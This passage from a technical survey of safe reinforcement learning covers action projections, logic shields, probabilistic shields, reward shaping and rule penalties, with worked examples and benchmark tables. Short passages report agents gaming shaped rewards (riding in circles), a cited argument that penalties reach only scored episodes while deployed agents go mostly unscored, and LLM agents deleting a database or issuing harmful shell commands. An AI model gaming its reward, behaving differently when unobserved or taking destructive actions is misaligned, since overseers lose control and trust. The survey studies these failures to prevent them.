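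NFWPO's low violation rate held up better. In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) sampled 100 actions from each trained policy at every step of a test episode. On HalfCheetah, 97% of NFWPO's samples were permitted, in line with the 2021 result. At least 92% were permitted on each of the other robots and the communication network, but only 73% and 84% on the two bike-sharing tasks, so NFWPO still needs the final projection.

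### Other ways to map outputs to permitted actions

A forbidden output can be replaced by a permitted action other than the closest one. *Solving Online Threat Screening Games using Constrained Action Space Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced α-projection, which moves the output in a straight line towards a chosen point inside the permitted set and stops at the set's edge. Outputs on different lines lead to different actions, so less of the gradient disappears. But with only one motor, α-projection is the same as clipping, and an output of −2 still has a gradient of zero.

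Kasaura and colleagues proposed radial squashing, which compresses all outputs smoothly into the set. The gradient never vanishes completely, but it can become tiny. With a centre of 0.5, for example, an output of −2 becomes a power of 0.00005, and only 0.018% of the gradient remains. Both mappings performed about as well as projection layers in the benchmark and needed much less computing time.

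*FlowPG* (2024) replaces the projection with a generative model that learns from examples of permitted actions. According to *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), producing those examples in advance is hard when the constraints are complicated. The learned model is also only approximate. In tests by Hung and colleagues, between 59% and 98% of FlowPG's samples were permitted, depending on the task.

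### Which logical rules fit

Frank-Wolfe needs a convex set of permitted actions, and whether a rule provides one depends on how it uses "and", "or" and "if". Linear limits joined by "and" always give a convex set, because the intersection of convex sets is convex. An if-then rule causes no difficulty if its condition depends only on the state. For example, "if the road is wet, drive at 50 km/h or less" permits one range of speeds on a wet road and another on a dry one, and both ranges are convex.

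A rule with "or" usually makes the set of permitted actions non-convex. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle on the left or right, so its position across the road must be at most −1 metre or at least 1 metre, with road edges at −3 and 3. Positions −1 and 1 are both permitted, but their average, 0, is a collision. If the car is at −1 and the gradient favours moving right, the best permitted position is 3, and a Frank-Wolfe step of size 0.1 moves the car a tenth of the way there, to −0.6, where it hits the obstacle.

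An if-then rule implicitly contains an "or" when its condition concerns the action. Suppose the agent chooses a speed and a following distance under the rule "if the speed is above 50 km/h, keep at least two seconds behind the car in front". An action is permitted if the speed is at most 50 km/h or the distance is at least two seconds. The rule therefore permits 50 km/h with a one-second gap and 90 km/h with a two-second gap, but not their average, 70 km/h with a 1.5-second gap.

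Requiring whole numbers causes the same problem. A station can hold 30 or 31 bikes but not 30.5, so the theorem covers the bike-sharing tasks only if the agent may allocate fractions of a bike.

Markgraf and colleagues note that engineers commonly restore convexity by replacing a complicated safe set with a convex set inside it, such as only the positions to the left of the obstacle. The agent then obeys the original rule, but it cannot pass on the right even when that is much better.

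Another solution is to average action probabilities. Policies that never choose a forbidden action, such as a lockdown in the city example, form a convex set, so their average never chooses it either. Averaging "always left" with "always right" gives a policy that picks each side half the time and never the middle. A softmax network trained to match these probabilities would still give the forbidden action a positive probability, so it also needs an action mask to remove that action.

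An alternative to averaging is to draw actions from the network's distribution and reject any that the rules forbid, as Hung and colleagues do. This requires only a test of whether an action is permitted. The accepted actions follow the original distribution cut off at the edge of the permitted set, the kind of policy that *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (2025) studies. If only 1% of the distribution is permitted, the agent needs 100 draws on average to find a permitted action. To avoid this, training penalises each forbidden draw and treats it as a move that leaves the state unchanged. On most tasks, the method solved 100 to 100,000 times fewer quadratic programmes than competing methods, though at test time it still projected any forbidden actions onto the permitted set.

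### Sets defined by first-order logic

The studies so far take the permitted set as given, usually as a few inequalities. In *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) generate the permitted set in each state from rules in first-order logic. Their method, LIRL, handles actions that combine a discrete choice with numerical values. In their main test, a simulated factory, the agent assigns a job to a robot and sets the robot's trajectory. The rules limit each robot's capacity and joint speeds, and set the order of the assembly steps.

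The network outputs a short list of numbers, z, which LIRL converts into a permitted action in two stages. It first treats z as scores for the possible assignments and uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching jobs to machines, to find the permitted assignment with the highest total. It then solves a quadratic programme to find the permitted trajectory closest to the one that z describes. In the obstacle example, such a method would first choose a side and then find the nearest position on that side. Because each side is convex, the second stage would work even though the rule contains an "or".

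Wan and colleagues prove that the result satisfies every rule for any state and any z, even before training. The proof assumes that a permitted action always exists and that every assignment the first stage can pick has a permitted trajectory. The researchers say the second assumption holds by design. If a wall blocked the left side and the first stage could still choose left, the second stage would have no solution.

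Like any rule that looks only one step ahead, the projection can also lead the agent to a state with no permitted action. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints from states where the policy can keep satisfying them.

LIRL recorded no violations in any of the tests.

| Test | LIRL | PDQN | HPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
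| Traffic lights, violations in one hour | 0 | 0 | 372.8 |
| Car charging, violation rate | 0% | 24.8% | 57.3% |

*PDQN and HPPO are learning algorithms for actions that combine choices and numbers.*

LIRL's zero rule violations follow from its construction, so its performance results are more informative. Its traffic queues were 43.5% shorter than those of PDQN, which also broke no rules. In the simulated factory, the researchers gave the other algorithms action masks, because without masks these algorithms kept breaking rules and did not converge. With 100 jobs and five robot cells, LIRL reached 95% of its final performance after 22 episodes, while the next fastest algorithm took 181. Replacing the projection with a mask, while keeping the same learning algorithm, lowered the return from −31.9 to −67.2. With ten jobs and three cells, the difference was small (−9.9 against −10.5).

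LIRL also ran in a real factory that makes lift-door parts. It completed an order in 132.1 seconds, compared with 178.7 seconds under the existing schedule, and used 43% less electricity. The order had only five pieces, so the test shows that the method can run in a factory but is weak evidence of typical savings.

The method guarantees that every action is permitted, but not that the policy will learn. As with any projection, many values of z still lead to the same action, and a small change in z can switch a job to a different robot. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general proof of convergence for such mixed, non-convex sets. Their physical constraints are also linear, and the rules cannot change over time.

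Other recent methods also build the constraints into the conversion from output to action. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) uses an exact formula to map a fixed set of outputs onto the permitted actions in each state. This mapping can produce every permitted action and no others.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman-Taylor Score Decoding for Markov Decision Processes with State-Dependent Feasible Action Sets*, train a network to output scores, and a solver picks the permitted action that is best under those scores. In their queueing network, the solver picked the assignment of customers to servers with the highest total score. The search resembles step 2 of FWPO, but the agent carries out the solver's choice directly, so the permitted set can be non-convex, as it is when actions must be whole numbers. The agent learns by ordinary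 policy gradients on the scores, without differentiating the solver.

However, some permitted policies cannot be learned because no scores produce them. If the solver maximised a weighted sum of the two motors' powers, it would choose a corner such as (1, 0) and never (0.6, 0.1). Chen and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best permitted policy is at most the sum of an error from this restriction and an error from imperfect learning. In simulations, their policies were close to optimal in small queueing networks and did considerably better than the benchmarks in larger ones.

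## Conditioning a policy on a rule: logic shields and action masks, 2018 to 2026

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, a program can enforce a rule without projections or convex sets. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. This conditions the policy on the rule. Each new probability is the chance that the original policy picks that action, given that it picks a permitted one. Deciding which actions to forbid is harder, especially when an action does no harm until several steps later or when the agent's sensors are unreliable.

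### A shield that plans ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017; conference version 2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields from formal verification into reinforcement learning. In one example, an agent learns to save energy while controlling the valve that fills a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the agent must also wait three seconds after opening or closing the valve before moving it again.

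The designer writes the rules in temporal logic and supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment can do. A program combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment can produce any observation the abstraction allows, and the agent responds with an action. The program finds every state from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that are guaranteed to lead to one of these states.

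For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because at 3 litres, three seconds of full outflow with the valve closed could empty the tank.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rules, during training or afterwards, and that the shield always leaves at least one action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation. Learning algorithms that converge without a shield still converge with one if the agent can observe the shield's internal state, such as the time since the valve last moved.

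All of this depends on the abstraction covering everything the real environment can do. If 3 litres a second can flow in, opening the valve at 93 litres can flood the tank. The shield also stops working once an observation contradicts the abstraction, because that outcome is a win for the agent in the game, and every action is permitted from then on.

In a driving simulator, the shielded agent never crashed, while the unshielded one still crashed at the end of training. In the tank, both shielded and unshielded agents found the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that turns a shield into a list of permitted actions at each step. In one of its grid worlds, an unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but slipped into lava throughout training.

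### When some risk is acceptable

The original shield blocks any action that could lead to disaster, however unlikely, which may rule out most actions in an unpredictable environment. A common alternative permits actions that are only somewhat riskier than the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how these small risks can add up.

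In their example, an agent passes through three stages. The last has an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster, and at each of the first two the agent can take or avoid an extra 10% risk. If the designer accepts a total risk of up to 20%, the agent can take one extra risk (1 − 0.9² = 19%) but not both (1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%). Considered alone, each extra risk raises the total from 10% to 19%, so a shield that evaluates each stage separately permits both risks or neither.

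Heck and colleagues also prove that, for any limit on total risk strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. Because a shield observes only one room in each run, a shield that leaves both policies alone must also leave alone a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms, even though that policy's total risk is 100%.

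The practical solution gives up some permissiveness. The shield starts by permitting only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded decisions and permits each one only if the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The shield is safe at every stage and gradually becomes less restrictive, but it may need many recorded decisions.

Calculating these risks in advance for every state can take a lot of computation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that calculates them while the agent is acting, and only for the next few steps. In a two-player version of the game Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. The shield compares each action with the safest one available, so it always permits at least one, even if every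 action is dangerous. Because it only looks a limited number of steps ahead, the agent can still enter a state where it can't avoid a later danger.

These methods also need the probability of each outcome. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where these probabilities are unknown beforehand. Its method estimates them as the agent explores and computes the shield from the estimates. The agent therefore has to explore before the shield is reliable, and the paper names the balance between exploration and safety as one of the method's challenges.

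### Weighting actions by their safety

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, do not divide actions into permitted and forbidden ones. Their shield estimates the probability P(safe|s,a) that action a is safe in state s, and reweights the policy accordingly:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) / P(safe|s)

The denominator is the probability that the original policy picks a safe action, which is the sum of P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) over all actions. The formula is Bayes' rule, with the policy as the prior and safety as the evidence. The prior is over the actions in one state, not over whole policies. If every safety probability is 0 or 1, the formula acts as an exact mask, giving unsafe actions zero probability and rescaling the rest.

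Suppose a car has a possible obstacle ahead, and its policy is to accelerate with probability 0.5, steer with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2.

| Action | Policy π | Chance of being safe | Product | Shielded policy π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Steer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Brake | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.52 | 1.00 |

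The original policy picks a safe action with probability 0.52. The shielded policy does so with probability 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 1.0, or about 0.86.

The shield never lowers this chance. If p is the safety of an action and E is an average under the original policy, the original chance is E[p]. The shielded chance is the sum of π⁺ · p, which equals E[p²]/E[p]. The gain is therefore (E[p²] − E[p]²)/E[p], the variance of p divided by its mean, and neither of these can be negative. In the example, the gain is 0.178/0.52 = 0.34.

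The variance is zero if all the actions the policy might take are equally safe. The shield then changes nothing, even if each action has only a 10% chance of being safe. If no action has any chance of being safe, the formula divides zero by zero. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), which uses a mask of zeros and ones, switches to a default policy in such states. The paper also warns that an inaccurate shield can remove the best safe action.

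The proof applies to safety as the shield estimates it. If the shield wrongly rates acceleration as 90% safe and braking as 10% safe, it makes the policy more likely to accelerate and therefore more dangerous.

### Training through the shield

Yang and colleagues calculate the safety probabilities with ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical facts and rules. In their driving example, a neural network estimates from an image that there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8. Under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Acceleration is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

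The system compiles the program once into a circuit of additions and multiplications, whose derivatives are easy to calculate. For example, if q is the probability of an obstacle, acceleration is safe with probability 1 − 0.9q, and the derivative with respect to q is −0.9. Gradients can pass through the logic to the policy network and, in principle, to the network that recognises obstacles. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the recognition networks first and froze them, so training on reward could not lead the agent to overlook obstacles.

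Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), a training method, replaces the policy π with the shielded policy π⁺ in the policy gradient. The softmax derivative I − π then becomes I − π⁺. Many earlier systems drew actions from the shielded policy but used I − π, as if the shield were absent.

Suppose a mask blocks acceleration in the example, which leaves steering at 0.6 and braking at 0.4. Steering has a return of 1.0 and braking 1.2. The correct gradient lowers the steering score by 0.05 and raises the braking score by 0.05. With I − π, the steering score rises by 0.28 and the braking score by 0.26, so steering becomes more likely relative to braking even though its return is lower. Subtracting the shielded policy's average return from each return makes the two gradients equal on average, so the mismatch matters most when the program estimates that average badly.

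Training through the shield on reward alone can undo the shield wherever safety is uncertain. The shield adds log P(safe|s,a) to each action's score. An action that is certainly unsafe gets minus infinity, which no reward can offset. But an action that has a 10% chance of being safe loses only 2.3 relative to a completely safe one, and the policy network can cancel that loss by raising the action's score by 2.3.

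For this reason, PLPG adds a safety loss, −log P(safe|s), which uses the shielded policy's chance of a safe action. The loss is 0 for a completely safe policy and 0.15 for the shielded policy in the table. A coefficient α sets its weight. (The printed gradient has the wrong sign for this term. Followed upwards, it would make the policy less safe.)

The safety loss is still a soft rule. Suppose α is 1 and the car can only accelerate, which has a 10% chance of being safe, or brake, which is always safe. If accelerating earns up to 0.9 more than braking, the best policy for the combined objective never accelerates. If it earns 2 more, the best policy accelerates 61% of the time, and if it earns at least 9 more, the best policy always accelerates.

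Yang and colleagues state that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in every state. The shield is then an exact mask, the safety loss is zero, and the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient on the permitted actions, which is guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. The claim also requires at least one safe action in every state. Perfect sensors alone do not provide perfect safety information, because a rule that assigns a crash a probability of 0.9 leaves safety uncertain even when the obstacle is clearly visible.

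### Fewer violations, but still thousands

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three simulated tasks, each with an easier and a harder version. The agent had to collect stars among stationary fires, collect them while avoiding moving ghosts, or drive round a track without touching the grass. They compared PLPG with PPO, a standard algorithm without a shield; VSRL, which rejects any action its shield classifies as unsafe; and ε-VSRL, a variant that occasionally accepts a rejected action. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps, with five runs each.

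| Agent | Return | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no shield | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| VSRL, perfect sensors | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| PLPG, perfect sensors | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| VSRL, noisy sensors | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| PLPG, noisy sensors | 0.68 | 0.33 |

*Averages over the six versions, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.*

The paper's headline figure of 50.2% fewer violations than PPO does not match these results. With perfect sensors, the average falls from 0.78 to 0.34, which is 44 points or 57%. Many violations remain, and in the task with one ghost, PLPG's 0.65 corresponds to about 4,550.

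The paper argues that rounding noisy sensor readings to 0 or 1, as VSRL must, harms safety. But the noisy sensors were over 99% accurate, and VSRL did slightly better with them than with perfect ones. Much of VSRL's disadvantage came from the driving task, where the safety rules ignored the car's inertia. There, VSRL with perfect sensors scored 18 points higher on violations than an agent with no shield. PLPG had the same incomplete rules but could learn to compensate for them, because it is allowed to take actions that are unsafe under the rules.

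Training for reward did seem to undo the shield's protection when the safety loss was missing. In the easier task with stationary fires, PLPG without the loss had no violations with perfect sensors. With noisy sensors, its return rose from 0.66 to 0.95, but its violations rose to 0.29. Adding the safety loss cut violations to 0.01 and return to 0.74. Increasing the loss's weight, α, did not always help. Averaged over all six versions with noisy sensors, violations were 0.49 without the loss, about 0.35 with α between 0.1 and 1, and 0.60 with α = 5.

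Looking further ahead improved both safety and return in the one-ghost task, at a rapidly growing cost.

| Steps ahead | Circuit size | Time to evaluate | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | not reported | not reported |

The circuit generally grows exponentially with the number of facts and rules, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so this approach cannot look many steps ahead.

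### Shielding behaviours that last several steps

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid the large circuit by learning long-term safety from experience. Their agent chooses between options, behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The safety of an option is the probability that every step is safe, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. Small risks add up here too, so ten steps that are each 95% safe make an option that is only about 60% safe.

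The agent estimates this quantity step by step. The safety of the rest of an option equals the safety of the next action multiplied by the safety of whatever remains after it, or by 1 if the option ends there. The table applies this rule repeatedly to an option with three steps left, each 90% safe, starting from an arbitrary guess of 0.5.

| Steps remaining | Initial guess | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
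|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.729 |

Ascari and colleagues prove that if no option lasts longer than N steps, N exact updates give the correct values from any initial guess. Exact updates require a model of the environment, so in practice a neural network called the safety critic learns the values from observed transitions. The theorem does not cover the critic's errors. The one-step probabilities come from the same kind of logic program as before. The agent then uses Yang and colleagues' formula to reweight its options by their estimated safety.

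The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city. On a large map, the agent had to make a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. On a smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous move 30% of the time, which made it risky to brake or turn late. The baselines were PPO with single actions, PPO with the one-step logic shield, and three versions of PPO with options. One had no safety mechanism, one received a penalty for violations, and one used a Lagrangian to limit them. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, with ten runs.

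| Map and baseline | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Large, options without safety | near-zero violations | 87% fewer |
| Large, options with Lagrangian | near-zero violations | 83% fewer |
| Small, options with Lagrangian | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small, options with penalty | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Small, one-step logic shield | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

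*Violations under option shielding, compared with each baseline.*

On the large map, the other three baselines had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Option shielding solved both maps. The results for a critic trained alongside the policy are more relevant to learning in a real city, because collecting data to train the critic beforehand could itself cause violations. In tuning runs on the large map, the Lagrangian baseline had about 770 violations, and an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130.

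The experiments assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and the researchers defined the options by hand. The critic's output is never exactly zero, so even a clearly unsafe option keeps some probability. An option's safety covers only the time until it ends, so a safe drive can finish at a junction from which every road is dangerous.

### Learning which actions to mask

The logic shields above need someone to supply sensors that turn an image into facts. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train the sensors together with the policy. In one of their tasks, the agent fills in a Sudoku-like grid from images of handwritten digits. The designer specifies that no number may appear twice in a row or column and that no cell may contain two numbers. The agent gets no labels for the digits, only feedback on whether each move broke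 a rule.

A neural network estimates the probability of each possible description of the grid, and a logical circuit gives probability zero to any description that breaks the designer's constraints. The program takes the most likely description and masks every action whose conditions it doesn't meet. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions and trains the policy with PPO. The record of which moves broke a rule trains the neural network.

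The researchers tested the method, NSAM, on 16 tasks. The baselines included PPO, PLPG and KCAC, an earlier method that uses logical constraints to reduce invalid actions. The table shows the largest tasks in three of the four domains and one of the graph-colouring tasks.

| Task | PPO | KCAC | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5×5 | −5.2 / 100% | −0.5 / 94.9% | −3.3 / 18.3% | 2.7 / 4.3% |
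| Ten queens on a chessboard | −0.6 / 100% | −0.8 / 100% | −1.6 / 98.2% | 1.0 / 1.5% |
| Graph colouring, fourth graph | −2.3 / 100% | 0.3 / 85.4% | −2.1 / 11.2% | 1.0 / 0.2% |
| Sudoku from images, 5×5 | −2.2 / 100% | −2.9 / 88.5% | −1.4 / 53.7% | 0.8 / 2.5% |

*Final reward / share of episodes with at least one violation. Five runs per task.*

Across all 16 tasks, NSAM's violation rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%, and PLPG's from 5.9% to 98.2%. In a separate test, NSAM trained on a single forbidden move lowered the probabilities of four related moves, while PPO with a Lagrangian lowered only the probability of the move it was trained on. Replacing the logical circuit with an ordinary neural network made learning highly unstable.

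NSAM applies a hard mask based on the network's best guess about what an image shows. If the network is 60% sure that the image shows a 3 and 40% sure that it shows an 8, the mask treats the 3 as certain. It may then block a correct move or permit a forbidden one, whereas a probabilistic shield would only adjust the probabilities of the moves. NSAM also broke rules more often early in training, before the network had learned to recognise the digits, and it needed those violations to learn.

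The mask also checks only the next move. In a 3×3 grid, a row may already contain 1 and 2 while the column through its empty cell contains a 3. Every earlier move was legal, but no number fits in that cell. Once the other cells are full, the mask blocks every action, and the formula again divides zero by zero. A shield like the one Alshiekh and colleagues built would have blocked the move that led there.

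### Taking the shield away

A policy trained behind a shield may be unsafe without it. With an exact mask, the probability of a blocked action is zero, so its derivative I − π⁺ is zero too. Training therefore never adjusts that action's score directly, and removing the mask leaves the action with whatever probability the network gives it. Probabilistic shields have a similar problem. If training settles on the shielded policy in the car example, removing the shield lowers the chance of a safe action from 0.86 to 0.52.

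Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents to play Snake and let each play 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Two of the agents received a penalty of 100 for every action the shield blocked.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

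The agent trained without a shield did best when no shield was in place, because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalizing blocked actions closed only part of the gap. All four agents performed about equally well with a shield.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) also found that agents whose shield is suddenly switched off have come to rely on it too heavily. It proposes gradually lowering the probability of applying the shield during training, so that the agent experiences the consequences of unsafe actions while it can still learn from them. The shield's safety guarantee is lost during that period. Alshiekh and colleagues recommend keeping the shield on permanently, because an agent's final policy may include unsafe actions even if the agent is penalized for every correction.

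## Rules as rewards, penalties and guidance for neural policies, to 2026

A shield changes what the agent does as it acts. Many designers instead put the rule into the signal that trains the network, usually as extra reward for following it or a penalty for breaking it. The trained policy then acts without any check. The form of the extra reward determines how much influence the rule keeps, because some bonuses cancel out over time while others reduce the total reward with each violation.

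### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping adds extra reward to guide learning, but a careless bonus can change which policy is best. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, moving forward and then back earns 3 − 2 = 1, so a cyclist who repeats this forever earns more than one who reaches the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

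Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Each step adds γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), which the discount also multiplies by γ. Everything cancels except −Φ(s) for the first state, and that amount is the same whatever the agent does. (Without discounting, the proof also requires every policy to end in a final state with potential zero.)

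Suppose the example city has a potential of −3 while the shop is locked and 0 while it is open, with γ = 0.5. Locking the open shop then earns 0.5 × (−3) − 0 = −1.5. Reopening it a week later earns 0 − (−3) = 3, which is worth 1.5 at the time of the lockdown. The two cancel, so lockdown keeps its Q of −4 and is still the best action. A plain penalty of 1.5 for locking the shop would lower that Q to −5.5, making testing, at −5, the best action.

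Advice in this form therefore cannot forbid anything that the reward favours. If breaking the rule was optimal before, it is still optimal afterwards, however large the weight on Φ. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the decision process. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses the theorem as a safeguard. Its agent receives frequent bonuses for its position, in a form that does not widen the gap between the reward and what the designer wants.

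The potential can, however, change the speed of learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, when a Q-learning agent keeps its estimated Q-values in a table, shaping with Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates and leaving the reward unchanged. Given the same experience, the two learners make the same updates and choose actions with the same probabilities. The advice thus gives the learner a head start, like the rule in the first tree of a boosted policy. But it can also slow learning, since a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need exponentially long to find the goal.

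For a softmax policy with exact gradients, the potential makes no difference because it shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so any benefit comes from better estimates. Klassen points out that if Φ(s) equals the best value attainable from s, the best shaped value of every state is zero. The consequences of an action then show up in the next reward, so the agent no longer has to learn about the distant future.

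### System III: a bonus for every safe step

*System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) does not preserve this invariance. The designer writes a rule about states in first-order logic, such as "stay at least a certain distance from every hazard". A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent receives an extra reward of 1 if the predicted state satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise.

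This bonus does not cancel out, so it can change the best policy. Each violation loses the agent 1 unit of reward, so the agent should break the rule whenever doing so earns more than that. The bonus can also reward delay. Ignoring discounting, an agent that safely finishes a task in 10 steps for a reward of 20 collects 30, while one that stays safe and does nothing for 100 steps collects 100. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses in rewards written by language models can likewise favour longer episodes.

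The prediction adds another source of error. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a robot crossing a slippery grid reaches the intended cell 85% of the time. If the network predicts that cell, the robot earns the full bonus even though the step sometimes ends in an unsafe cell.

The main tests used three simulated robots from Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. Each robot faced only static hazards in one setting and both static and moving hazards in another.

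| Method | Return | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 17% |
| TRPO | 1.00 | 42% |
| PPO with a Lagrangian | 0.53 | 65% |
| TRPO with a Lagrangian | 0.61 | 84% |
| System III | 0.75 | 95% |

*Averages of the six detailed results, with three runs each. The paper's own summary gives 0.15 and 83% for PPO with a Lagrangian, which does not match its detailed results.*

These figures are measurements, and the method does not guarantee them. They also do not show how well the rule works when the reward conflicts with it. In Safety Gym, Barez and colleagues left out the environment's reward and trained only on the rule, which required the robot to avoid hazards and stay near the goal button.

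The rule's bonus is always 1 and has no adjustable weight of its own, so the rule's strength depends on the units of the environment's reward. The training objective weights the total reward by 0.15 and the prediction error by 0.3, and Barez and colleagues do not explain either choice.

### Penalties for agents built on language models

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that, in general, reward can teach a policy to treat a violation as undesirable but cannot remove it from the options the policy weighs. The paper also stresses that training applies the penalty only in episodes that somebody scores, while most of what deployed agents do is unscored.

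Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, measured how much penalties can achieve. Their agents are language models that carry out tasks such as administering a computer or serving a customer. Rules include "check a precondition before acting" and "do not repeat a request that was just refused". A program checks every action against the rules, subtracting λ from the reward for a violation and adding β when the agent does what a rule requires.

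A common way to train such agents is to run several attempts at the same task and compare each one's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, they get the same reward and the agent learns nothing, unless penalties make their rewards differ. Suppose four attempts fail, each earning 0, and one of them also deletes a database, for a penalty of λ = 1. The average is −0.25, so the destructive attempt scores 0.75 below it and the others 0.25 above. Training then makes the deletion less likely, even though no attempt succeeded.

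An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. When Li and Shi trained on penalties alone, the success rate fell to zero in every run. They therefore keep the reward for success, penalise specific actions but not a lack of progress, and begin with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. They normalise the reward and penalty signals separately so that neither dominates, and reduce the rule's influence once compliance levels off.

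On their own test tasks, nearly all episodes had no violations, compared with almost none when training rewarded only success. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of real shell commands, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The success rate was 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference within the variation between runs. The agent trained with the penalty also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not become passive.

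These are again measured rates, and they come from rules that Li and Shi call outcome-neutral, meaning that breaking them does not decide whether the task succeeds. Breaking such a rule adds little reward, so even a modest λ can outweigh the gain. When a violation does increase reward, λ has to exceed the increase.

### Two ways to guide PPO

A rule can also guide a neural policy without changing the reward. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, do this in two ways for PPO. The task designer defines the predicates, such as "this door is locked". The rules themselves can come from experts, but in the experiments earlier systems had learned them on easy versions of the tasks. One rule for a grid with locked doors is

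toggle(X) ← door(X), locked(X), carryingKey(Z), sameColor(X,Z)

It recommends opening a locked door when the agent holds a key of the same colour.

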